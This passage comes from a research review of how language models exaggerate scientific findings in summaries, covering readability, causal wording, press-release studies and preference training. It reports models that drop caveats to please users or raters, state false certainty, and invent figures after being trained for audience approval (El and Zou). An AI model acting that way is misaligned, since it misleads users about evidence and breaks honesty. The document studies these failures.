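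Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplifications, with instructions to keep necessary technical terms and preserve the strength and scope of the claims. Their versions scored about one grade level harder than the model's (13.0 versus 12.1). Im and Färber ran no significance tests and didn't ask readers to rate the edited versions, so it is unclear whether readers would have noticed the difference. The evidence that the model lost precision comes from comments and examples, with no count of how often it overstated a finding.

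A direct test would ask a model to summarize the same abstracts at several reading levels, with and without a word limit, and count how many conditions, hedges and caveats remained in each summary. Nobody seems to have done this. Yun and colleagues asked only for a fifth-grade version. *PlainMedScale* (2026) describes a collection of medical texts at four levels of difficulty, which would suit such a test. However, its experiment had a model rewrite texts at just one level and scored the results for readability.

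### Shorter, simpler or more certain

Short summaries can be hard to read. Lyu and Ke asked five models for very short summaries of biomedical abstracts and gave each model the word count of a researcher's summary, which averaged 25 words. Four of the models wrote far more than that. All five produced text harder to read than the abstracts, at grade levels from 18 to 24, compared with 16 for the abstracts and 15 for the researchers' summaries. The models used many technical terms in long sentences. Users who ask only for a short summary may therefore get a dense one, which could still contain the conditions that a simpler version would lose.

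Simplifying doesn't always make a claim sound more certain either. Belem and colleagues found that four of five models changed the certainty of radiology findings less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. For GPT-5.4-nano, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 25.8% to 12.5%. Only Gemini's share rose, from 24.3% to 26.8%. This fits the observation that "may" barely makes a sentence harder to read. But a radiology finding describes a single patient, so it has no wider group or length of study to leave out. The models could also have dropped other details without affecting the score, which measures only certainty.

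### What training rewards

Some developers build readability into their systems. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a program that answers questions about diabetes and rewrites each answer until it scores at a sixth-grade reading level. It reached that level at least 96.7% of the time. A reading level, like a word limit, is easy to check automatically, but a model trained to meet one would not be penalized for dropping a condition from a finding unless its developers also scored faithfulness.

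Contests for simplification systems create similar incentives. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes an entry that writes several versions of a scientific text and keeps the one with the best estimated score. The contest's score compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with those in human simplifications, and the organizers treat unfaithful content as a separate task. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, instead combined readability, relevance and factual consistency in one score. This is an improvement, although a system could still make up for some lost accuracy by writing more simply.

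These are specialized systems, and general assistants learn more from human raters' preferences. If those raters resemble the readers in Im and Färber's study, they will usually prefer the simpler answer and overlook lost precision. PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* describes another sign of this preference. Markowitz had GPT-4 write lay summaries of 800 scientific abstracts and showed pairs of model and human summaries to 274 Americans. The simpler AI summaries increased trust in scientists. But neither study used the summaries to train a model, and Jonas and colleagues found that a scientific style can earn more trust than an easy one.

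Raters' preferences about length probably work in the opposite direction. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, and longer answers have more room for conditions and caveats. So training may favor simple language but not brevity, in which case the pressure to be brief would come mainly from users who ask for a sentence or two. A developer who penalizes length to correct for this tendency would remove some of the room for caveats.

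This makes readability an uncertain explanation for the rise in overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee found. They gave LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3 the same summary request without specifying a reading level, so readability could explain the difference only if the newer model writes more briefly or simply by default. Researchers could check this by comparing the length and reading level of the two models' summaries and testing whether the simpler summaries were more likely to generalize. Even then, readability would not explain a change from "was associated" to "is associated", because the two are equally short and easy to read.

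## Turning associations into causes

Researchers have studied causal wording more than any other kind of exaggeration, partly because it is easy to check. A coder can usually identify a causal exaggeration just by knowing that the study was observational and that the report uses a verb such as "lowers". Deciding whether a claim is too broad takes more thought, because the coder has to consider who took part in the study and how they differ from everyone else.

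The mistake is also easy to make because "linked to a lower risk", "may lower the risk" and "lowers the risk" differ by only a word or two. Haelle's *Caveats about causality in medical studies linked to more accurate news coverage* gives the made-up headline "Vodka causes sexually transmitted infections". The accurate version, "Vodka consumption associated with increased risk of sexually transmitted infections", is twice as long. Most people would guess that vodka works by making sex more likely, but Haelle points out that few medical findings are so obvious.

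The causal version is also more useful. Someone deciding whether to drink coffee wants to know how it will affect her liver, and she can't learn that from an association.

### How readers rank causal phrases

Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how strongly one thing seemed to cause another. The phrases fell into three groups:

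- direct statements, such as "makes" and "increases", which seemed the most causal
- statements with "can", such as "can increase"
- "might cause", "linked" and "associated with"

Readers didn't consistently distinguish the phrases in the last group, even though "might cause" suggests a cause and "associated with" does not. When the researchers recounted the university releases that Sumner and colleagues had collected, using readers' categories, the share with exaggerated causal claims fell from 33% to 19%. So roughly four in ten of the original exaggerations were changes in wording that readers tend to miss.

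Readers may treat these phrases alike because they take "might cause" as a mere association, or because they take "associated with" as a weak causal claim. The second explanation fits Gershman and Ullman's finding that people read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" as meaning that X causes Y. When the sentence was "X is associated with Y", people inferred instead that Y causes X.

A writer can also suggest a cause by explaining an association, according to *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*. An assistant might write that coffee "is associated with" less liver disease and then describe how coffee could protect liver cells. A coder who checked only the verb would find nothing wrong, but the user might still conclude that coffee protects the liver.

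### How often causal wording goes beyond the evidence

Many papers already use causal wording for observational results. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) describes a program that sorted the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts by the strength of their claims. It found a causal claim in 31.0% of them, counting "can" as causal but not "may".

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, studied the causal claims that press officers add to research findings. They matched press releases on EurekAlert!, the science news site, with the abstracts of the papers they described, and used a program to pick out the observational studies, which gave them 16,431 pairs from 2008 to 2020. They kept the 6,244 pairs in which the paper's conclusion claimed only a correlation, leaving out any that said one thing "may" cause another.

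Another program rated the headline and first two sentences of each release. A release counted as exaggerated if its headline made a direct causal claim, or if the headline made no claim and the next two sentences made a direct causal one. By this rule, 22% of the releases turned an association into a cause. The rate was 25% for universities and 17% for journal publishers.

The program made some mistakes. For example, it labeled a sentence about children at risk of breathing disorders "that can impair" their development as causal, although the main claim was only about risk. But the strict rule also excluded releases that went no further than "may" and those with a correlational headline but a causal sentence later on. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

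The rate declined slightly after 2010. Yu and colleagues found no sudden drop in 2014 or 2015, when British universities' press releases seemed to improve, so the British improvement was probably local or partly due to chance.

Neither of these counts shows whether a causal claim was justified, since some observational studies support a cause better than others. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined this using the 50 studies behind the health stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, along with 64 of those stories. Only seven of the studies were randomized trials. Two reviewers with graduate training independently rated how well each study supported a cause and how strongly the paper and the story implied one, and a third made the final decision.

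| Strength of causal language | Papers | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 17% |
| Moderate | 30% | 39% |
| Strong | 20% | 44% |

The reviewers rated 70% of the studies as giving low or very low support for a causal conclusion, and only 6% as giving high or very high support. The most common serious problem was a failure to account for confounders. When asked directly, reviewers considered the causal language too strong in 34% of the papers and 48% of the stories. When Haber and colleagues instead compared the reviewers' separate ratings of language and evidence, these figures rose to 42% and 67%.

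The stories also used stronger causal language than the papers in 55% of cases, equally strong language in 39% and weaker language in 6%. Haber and colleagues warn that these results do not apply to health news in general, because people may prefer to share overstated stories. The ratings were also subjective. The first two reviewers agreed on how to rate a paper's language only 47% of the time, although they had just three ratings to choose from.

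News written for experts has the same problem. Buhse and colleagues studied the news section of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal for German physicians. According to Bratton and colleagues, 45% of the headlines in that study made a stronger causal statement than the paper being covered.

### Detecting the change automatically

A reliable program for detecting causal exaggeration could check an assistant's summaries, or penalize exaggerated ones during training. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, created a test for such programs. They collected 663 pairs of sentences, each pair giving a finding as stated in the abstract and in the press release. They compared the strength of the claims using ratings that experts had made for the studies by Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues. The press release made a stronger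 claim than the abstract in 144 pairs, a weaker one in 113 and an equally strong one in 406.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, in two ways. In the first, the model compared the two sentences directly. To make this easier to learn, they turned the task into filling in a blank, as in "The media claims are ___", where words like "wrong" meant exaggeration and "identical" meant no change. In the second, the model rated the strength of the claim in each sentence separately, and the program compared the ratings.

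The researchers scored the results with macro-F1, which averages accuracy across the three possible answers so that a program can't do well by always choosing the most common one. A program that always answered "equally strong" would score about 25 out of 100. Direct comparison scored 47 at best, while separate ratings scored 57 with a small amount of training data and 61 with much more. However, separate ratings had an advantage because the correct answers also came from comparing two ratings.

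The programs had the most trouble with direct causal claims, especially with changes between a hedged cause ("may lower") and a direct one ("lowers"). They did best when both sentences were correlational, and also did well when a release exaggerated a correlational claim. Readers see a clear difference between "might" and a direct causal verb, so a developer who used such a program to check summaries would miss many of the changes that matter most to readers.

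*Causal Language in Observational Studies* cites two comparisons in which a small model trained to label causal claims had advantages over ChatGPT models at that task. Those comparisons are too old to include the leading models of 2026.

### Causal claims in models' summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee give a clear example of a model turning an association into a cause. ChatGPT-4o summarized an abstract about women who had once had gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. The abstract reported that having more of certain "optimal" factors that people can change "was associated with" a lower risk of developing type 2 diabetes later. ChatGPT-4o wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk".

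The new verb is the most serious change because it implies causation, when women with healthier habits may also differ in income, medical care or other ways that affect their risk. Changing "factor" to "choice" adds to the problem by suggesting that a woman could lower her risk just by deciding to. A scientist may read "significantly" as "unlikely to be due to chance", while a patient may read it as "by a lot".

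Peters and Chin-Yee list this example as a change from past to present tense, because their method has no category for causal claims. If ChatGPT had written that healthy habits "lowered the risk among the women in this study", their method would have counted the summary as faithful in scope, even though it made the same causal mistake. So their results can't show how often models turned associations into causes, or whether newer models did it more. The summaries are available online, so someone could find out by recoding those of observational studies for causal claims.

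No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted these changes in models' summaries while separating observational studies from trials. In the closest study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues gave three models 1,000 abstracts about obviously coincidental correlations, taken from a website that collects them. The models wrote a headline for each, first as a journalist and then as a senior researcher reporting the work on a university website.

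| Model | Causal headlines as a journalist | Causal headlines as a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |

Carro and colleagues compare these figures with the 22% that Yu and colleagues found for press releases. But Carro and colleagues counted headlines with "may" or "might" as causal, and Yu and colleagues did not, so the comparison may make the models look worse than they are. The abstracts are also unusual. One describes the "shockingly electrifying relationship" between Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo, and a model might reasonably write a joking headline for it.

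Warnings in the abstract did not reliably prevent causal headlines. Some abstracts stated that correlation does not imply causation, but in the journalist task GPT-4o Mini wrote slightly more causal headlines for these than for abstracts that used causal language. Claude's headlines reflected the abstract's wording more. About 86% were correlational when the abstract had the warning, compared with 72% when it used causal language.

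A user can also introduce the mistake. In a smaller experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, 2024) told the same models that the research in 100 such abstracts had found a "causal relationship". All three then wrote causal headlines more often, and the increase was largest for GPT-4o Mini. People often ask assistants questions that assume a cause, such as "How does coffee protect the liver?", and this result suggests that some models will answer as if the assumption were true.

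### Knowing the difference and applying it

To summarize the coffee study faithfully, a model only has to keep the word "associated". It doesn't need to understand confounders, so more capable models won't necessarily make fewer causal mistakes, even though they should understand confounders better.

Prior knowledge could make a model less faithful to the study it is summarizing. A model trained on reports of trials in which diet and exercise prevented diabetes might write that healthy habits lower the risk, even when the abstract it is summarizing reports only an association. The sentence would be true, but the study would not have shown it. Prior knowledge can't explain the headlines about Will Smith, since no other research shows that his films generate electricity.

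A model's understanding of causation matters more when the source text is wrong. If an abstract draws a causal conclusion from an observational study, a capable model could notice the problem and warn the user. To do so, it must recognize that the causal claim is weak, and models have had mixed results on tests of this ability.

*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether causal medical hypotheses were true. Most of the models accepted every true hypothesis, but they also accepted at least half of the false ones, and the worst accepted 83%. This looks more like a tendency to say yes than an ability to tell causes from associations. However, a model that knows an association doesn't prove a cause may still not know that a particular treatment doesn't work.

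Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues gave their three models sets of 20 to 100 patient records in which a drug made no difference to recovery. The models then rated the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100. Gemini's ratings averaged 34, Claude's 43 and GPT-4o Mini's 75. Gemini was the best of the three at judging the evidence, but it wrote causal headlines about twice as often as Claude. Three models are weak evidence, but the result suggests that recognizing a cause and writing carefully about one are separate skills.

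Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested the difference more directly by giving models the same facts with two kinds of request. Each of the six scenarios included a correlation with possible explanations other than causation. In one, firms that adopted AI had 15% lower labor costs on average, but they may have differed from other firms in size or industry. One request asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for advice that a manager could present at a meeting.

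An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group. A vague "please consider carefully" did not count. After the advice, Okumura added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The last column comes from a second run, in which the first answers were about as incautious as in the first run.

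| Model | Cautious when asked about causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The models could clearly explain what was wrong with the evidence, but they rarely did so unless the user brought up causes. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, where the manager asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the manager had already settled on a direction and wanted help with a proposal or an explanation, and only one of those 200 answers was cautious.

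These results may overstate the problem for summaries. A request for help persuading a meeting gives the model a reason to leave out doubts that a request for a summary doesn't. Answers that never stated a cause outright could also be classed as incautious, because a vague reservation scored too low to count as caution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for Claude Opus 4.7's own advice.

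Still, a better grasp of the difference between association and causation probably won't be enough to fix causal wording in summaries. Models that can already tell the two apart would have to do so without a reminder, and that depends on what their training rewards and how the user phrases the request. The added sentence worked well, but a user who knows to ask about causes is already less likely to be misled.

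A test could separate a model's ability to recognize that a study can't show a cause from its ability to avoid causal claims when summarizing that study. Researchers would give several generations of models the same abstracts, some from observational studies that claim only an association and some from randomized trials. Each model would summarize an abstract in one conversation and, in another, answer whether the study could show a cause. Coders would then count how often each model correctly answered that a study could not show a cause but used a causal verb in its summary. Including the trials would expose any model that avoided exaggeration by always writing "associated", which would understate what a good trial shows.

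Yu and colleagues' pairs would suit this test because they provide a human rate for comparison, which is 22% for press releases. About 470 model summaries and as many press releases would usually be enough to distinguish a 30% rate from a 22% rate. If newer models answered the question better but used causal verbs just as often, the problem would lie in their writing rather than their understanding.

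## The pressure to please an audience

A writer who understands a study may still exaggerate it to please an audience. But exaggeration can take hold even if audiences don't like it. A press officer who believes that caveats put reporters off will leave them out, even if that belief is wrong. Similarly, an assistant will learn to omit caveats if answers without them score higher in training, even if its users would rather have them.

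### What press officers expect

Press releases rarely include caveats. Among 428 university and journal releases about correlational research from 2011, only 62 (14%) had one about cause and effect. Sumner and colleagues presume that writers expect caveats to reduce news coverage, or expect reporters to cut them anyway. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues add that writers may think readers won't understand caveats.

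Press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* considered it important to include caveats but cared less about where in the text they appeared. Journalists point out that few people read a news story to the end, so many readers may miss a caveat in the last paragraph.

Some scientists admit to exaggerating too. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, what they call a surprising number of scientists were willing to describe their own press releases as exaggerated.

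### Coverage of exaggerated releases

If exaggeration attracts reporters, exaggerated releases should have higher news uptake, meaning a larger share of them lead to at least one news story. Sumner and colleagues checked this in their samples of university and journal releases. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Releases | Type of exaggeration | Uptake with exaggeration | Uptake without | Range for the difference (percentage points) |
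|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | More direct advice | 59% (50 of 85) | 52% (66 of 128) | −6 to 21 |
| University | Stronger causal claim | 57% (34 of 60) | 50% (61 of 122) | −9 to 22 |
| University | Animal results applied to humans | 50% (19 of 38) | 43% (29 of 67) | −13 to 27 |
| Journal | More direct advice | 34% (19 of 56) | 53% (101 of 191) | −34 to −5 |
| Journal | Stronger causal claim | 66% (23 of 35) | 49% (63 of 129) | −1 to 35 |

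All three ranges for university press releases include zero, so exaggeration had no clear advantage. In journal press releases, exaggerated advice was associated with less coverage. Among releases that made the news, exaggerated ones did not lead to significantly more stories. Universities that exaggerated more didn't get clearly more coverage either.

The evidence on causal claims is less reassuring than the separate results suggest. Across the two samples combined, 60% of releases that overstated causal claims received news coverage, compared with 49% of the rest, and the range for the difference runs from about −1 to 22 points. Sumner and colleagues correctly report that they found no evidence of a benefit, but a press officer who thinks a causal headline raises the chance of coverage by 10 points could still be right.

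Caveats didn't clearly reduce coverage. News outlets covered 69% of university releases with a caveat about a causal claim and 51% of those without, a difference that could just about be due to chance. In the combined samples, releases with caveats about advice were covered slightly less often than those without (48% compared with 56%). Bott and colleagues cite another observational study that linked caveats to slightly less coverage.

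These comparisons all involve different studies, which may not have been equally newsworthy. A press officer may exaggerate a dull study to compensate, and it may then get as much coverage as a more interesting one, which would hide the effect of the exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues also suggest that press officers may include caveats mainly when they already expect strong interest. To rule out such explanations, researchers need to change the releases themselves.

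### A trial with real press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues did this in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine UK press offices, at journals, universities and research funders, sent them drafts of health-related releases. The researchers randomly assigned suggestions to the 312 drafts in the final sample:

- For 64 drafts, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence. Observational studies got wording such as "may" or "associated", while experiments got "can" or a direct causal claim.
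- For 79 drafts, they suggested a statement about whether the study could show a cause. For an observational study this was a caveat, such as a sentence explaining that the study can't show that wine caused the extra cancer.
- For 80 drafts, they made both kinds of suggestion.
- For the other 89, they suggested only a harmless change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The researchers made a suggestion only where the draft needed one, and the press office could accept, edit or reject it. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories and coded them without knowing which group each story came from.

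They compared the results in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps each release in its randomly assigned group, even when the press office rejected the suggestion. An as-treated analysis ignores those groups and compares releases by their final wording.

| Outcome | Intention to treat: suggestion or none | As treated: feature present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% or 52% | 60% or 32% |
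| Main claims in the news that matched the evidence | 62% or 60% | 67% or 39% |
| News stories with a statement about causality | 15% or 10% | 20% or under 1% |
| News uptake, for releases with matched claims | 55% or 55% | 60% or 58% |
| News uptake, for releases with a causality statement | 53% or 56% | 66% or 52% |

(The paper's abstract gives the 60% and 58% the other way round, but the difference is not significant in either direction.)

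Neither analysis found a significant loss of coverage. In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the improvement in headlines was significant, and it came mainly from the group with both suggestions.

The random assignment avoids the problem with the earlier studies, because a dull study was equally likely to land in any group. But the suggestions didn't change many releases. Of the 144 drafts in the two groups for matching claims, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices accepted changes to 35 and rejected them for 24. The main claim ended up matching the evidence in 91% of the releases in these groups and 82% of the others. Because the releases were so similar, their equal uptake of 55% is only weak evidence about whether cautious wording reduces coverage.

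The contrast was larger for causality statements, which appeared in 40% of final releases where the researchers had planned to suggest them and 17% of the others. Uptake was 3 points lower in the groups with the suggestion. This could easily be chance, but if the drop were real and came entirely from the extra statements, adding a statement would have lowered a release's chance of coverage by about 13 points (3 divided by 0.23, the gap between 40% and 17%). The trial therefore can't rule out that these statements reduce coverage substantially.

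The as-treated analysis compares releases that actually differed, but the comparison is not randomized because press offices chose the final wording. They may have been more willing to add a caveat when the study was large or important enough to make the news anyway, which could explain why releases with causality statements had higher uptake.

The results for combinations of features are also hard to interpret. In the as-treated analysis, uptake was 51% for releases with matched claims but no causality statement, and 69% for releases with neither. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the order reversed, with uptake of 60% and 54% respectively. Adams and colleagues note that the trial was too small to test combinations properly.

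The as-treated figures are stronger evidence that press releases affect the wording of news than that they affect the amount of it. Statements about causality almost never appeared in the news unless the press release contained one. Reporters read press releases, and it is hard to think of another explanation for this pattern.

Press officers were also more willing to write cautiously than their earlier releases suggested. In 2014 and 2015, under 10% of these offices' releases about observational studies had an explicit caveat about causation, compared with over 30% of the drafts they sent to the trial, before they received any suggestions. The offices that joined may already have been changing their habits, so others might be more reluctant.

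### Whether caveats put people off

Bott and colleagues tested caveats in experiments where they controlled the whole text. In the first, 164 people each read nine short science stories online. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some also gave a specific reason for caution, and some had no caveat.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat made the scientists seem about 14 points less confident, and the specific one about 19 points less. Neither changed how interesting people found the stories by even half a point. A separate group of 99 people found the stories about equally easy to understand, rating them 82 on average without a caveat and 81 with either kind.

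Bott and colleagues also tested whether interest ratings were too crude to detect a caveat's effect. They had another 100 people, all under 25, read full press releases on subjects chosen to be appealing or unappealing to them. The appealing ones scored about 10 points higher for interest, so the scale could detect a difference. Adding a caveat changed the score by about 0.2 points.

Readers responded even to caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone reduces people's ability to tell what others are feeling, and presented an irrelevant detail about activity in part of the brain as a caveat. Such caveats made the scientists seem about 6 points less confident. Bott and colleagues take this as a reason to include caveats even when readers may not follow them. It also means readers can come away feeling cautious without knowing what the study's limitation was.

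Editors choose stories differently from readers, so the last experiment took place in a university's mock newsroom. Twenty-nine journalism students had 40 minutes to decide which press releases deserved a news story. The researchers varied whether each release contained a strong caveat about cause and whether its headline and main claim were worded strongly ("reduces") or weakly ("may reduce"). Neither the caveat nor the wording significantly affected the students' choices.

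When the students explained their decisions about releases with caveats, 17 of their reasons concerned the caveat or the need for more research, and 306 concerned something else, such as novelty or the size of the audience. This suggests that their training had not taught them to avoid such releases. Professional journalists may have learned to do so on the job, so the experiment can't establish how real newsrooms behave.

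### Hedged posts on social media

In most of these experiments, people read the whole story before rating it, and the caveat came at the end. A hedge in a headline or short post is harder to miss. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) found that such hedges may limit how widely findings spread.

Researchers used a program to score how uncertain the wording was in 2.2 million Twitter posts about research. They compared posts by the same user to separate the effect of wording from the user's popularity. Posts that were more uncertain by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, got about 4% fewer shares. The effect was small, but larger than the effects of moral or negative emotional language in the same data. However, the posts described different findings, and a user might write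 "may" for a weak or minor result and "shows" for an important one, which would get more shares anyway.

Stavrova and colleagues removed that problem with an experiment. They chose ten posts and had ChatGPT write a more certain and a less certain version of each. Each of 292 people then read one version of every post, five more certain and five less certain.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Certain version | Uncertain version |
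|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| Trust in the information | 4.38 | 3.91 |
| Usefulness to followers or friends | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Interest to followers or friends | 3.75 | 3.46 |

The certain versions did better on every measure, but the two versions of each post differed greatly in certainty. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic helps the body absorb protein or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. The original post had used only "may". On the program's scale, the uncertain versions were about 3.5 standard deviations more uncertain than an average post. The experiment shows that heavy hedging can put people off, but it doesn't show that a single "may" does.

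This difference could explain why Bott and colleagues found no loss of interest. They also asked people how interesting a story was to them, not whether they would share or trust it. Stavrova and colleagues add that verbal hedges tend to lower trust slightly, while numerical ranges don't seem to. An assistant might therefore lose less trust by writing that coffee drinkers had "30% to 60%" less liver disease than by adding "possibly".

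### What raters and reward models prefer

In preference training, raters are the audience that matters. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound sure of things they can't know. In one example, a chatbot states the time in Tokyo to the minute, then apologizes when the user points out that it can't access the current time.

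DeVilling also explains why a model's internal estimate of uncertainty wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Suppose a model assigns each of its answers a 70% probability and gets 70% of them right. Its probabilities are accurate, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, a user can't tell that 30% of the answers are wrong.

The essay makes an argument but presents no new data, and its claim about raters needs evidence. It also deals mainly with questions a model must answer without a source, whereas a model summarizing a study only has to preserve the doubts the scientists expressed.

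The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested support part of DeVilling's argument, since they were worse at recognizing a correct answer when it opened with a hedge. They may have learned to penalize hedges from raters who disliked them. But if answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" are wrong more often, a reward model could also learn to penalize the phrase from raters who were only choosing the better answer.

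Studies of readers don't clearly show whether raters would prefer hedged or confident answers. Stavrova and colleagues found that participants trusted heavily hedged posts less. But when Peters and colleagues asked people to choose the best wording for a finding, most chose one with "this study suggests". People who compare several wordings of the same claim may notice the hedge and approve of it, while people who see only one version may react mainly to how sure it sounds. Raters compare answers side by side, but the answers usually differ in many other ways, so raters may not notice a missing "suggests".

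The most useful test would give raters pairs of research summaries that differ only in a hedge or caveat. Half the raters would also see the paper's abstract. If only the raters without the abstract preferred the bolder summary, their preference would come from missing information rather than a taste for exaggeration.

### Training that penalizes hedging on purpose

Developers may also have reasons to discourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way to train a model to write long, detailed captions for images. A caption that calls an awning "red or orange" is harder to mark wrong than one that calls it red, so a model could raise its score by being vague. To prevent this, the AI model that judges the captions counts a hedge as an error when the image shows the answer clearly.

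The method then applies a further penalty. Software counts ambiguous phrases, such as "possibly" and "might be", and allows a certain number depending on the caption's length. If the caption goes over the allowance, its reward shrinks:

new reward = old reward × e^(−*c* × number of phrases over the allowance)

The constant *c* sets how harsh the penalty is. If *c* were 0.1, a caption with five phrases too many would keep about 61% of its reward.

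This makes sense for a picture of an awning, but "may" is often the correct word in a summary of research. A judge that compared each claim with the paper could recognize that, but a program that only counts phrases would penalize a faithful summary of a cautious abstract. *ClaimDiff-RL* deals only with images, so it shows how such a penalty works but doesn't show that any developer applies one to research summaries.

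In the same experiments, when the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the model learned to write shorter captions with fewer false details but more omissions. Such omissions may do more harm in a research summary than in an image caption. Leaving out who took part or how long the study lasted would broaden the claim while giving the model fewer details to get wrong. A reward that mainly penalized false details could therefore encourage overgeneralization even if no rater had ever preferred a confident answer.

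### Models tuned to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards only an audience's approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Of these three tasks, the posts are the closest to reporting on research. The instructions asked for posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

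For each article, the model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers, each with a short biography, and each reader chose a post. Some of the readers were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used the choices to train the model in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate the post that most readers preferred. In the second, which they call text feedback, it also learned to predict what the readers thought of the two posts.

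After training on 1,024 items for each task, the models wrote texts for another 1,024. GPT-4o checked them for several faults, including these:

| Fault | Model | Before training | After imitating the winners | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Invented figures in social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Invented figures in campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
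| Invented figures in campaign speeches | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

El and Zou call the invented figures "disinformation", but the check covered any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. For example, one post reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article reported at least 78. This is unfaithful to the source, but it differs from turning an association into a cause or a result about one group into a general claim.

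The 188.6% rise in disinformation highlighted in the paper's abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, a relative drop of 29%. Both models became more popular with the simulated readers. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and Llama's about 52.4%. Llama's posts therefore became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

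After Qwen imitated the winning sales pitches, misrepresentation in its own pitches rose by 57%, or about five more pitches in 1,024. Yet its pitches won almost exactly as often as before.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. They repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more popular. Qwen's rate of invented figures in posts fell slightly after it imitated the winners, from 2.7% to 2.4%, but rose to 4.8% after text feedback. For campaign speeches, the average change was zero. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose on average with both audiences.

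El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 real people, who each judged about half of 49 pairs. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama and the other from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted.

This check supports the simulation of people's preferences, but only for sales pitches. It doesn't show that people like false claims. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so the preference must have come mostly from something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real people, unlike the simulated ones, can draw on outside knowledge and may punish claims they recognize as invented.

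The experiment shows that training a model for approval can make it less faithful even when it is instructed to be faithful. It doesn't show that this always happens, or that it affects more capable models more, since both models were about the same size and small by 2026 standards.

### Guessing what people like and measuring it

A press officer gets little feedback on whether exaggeration works. Suppose it raised uptake from 50% to 57%, as the university figures for causal claims suggest it might. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, she would need to compare about 800 exaggerated releases with 800 accurate ones. Few press officers will ever write that many, so they could stay mistaken about the effect of exaggeration throughout their careers.

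Developers can collect far more comparisons, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 52% of raters prefer a summary of the coffee study without the caveat about alcohol, and 48% prefer the one with it. In the usual formula for reward models, this means the summary without the caveat scores 0.08 points higher. If training on that score fully succeeds,

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / *β*)

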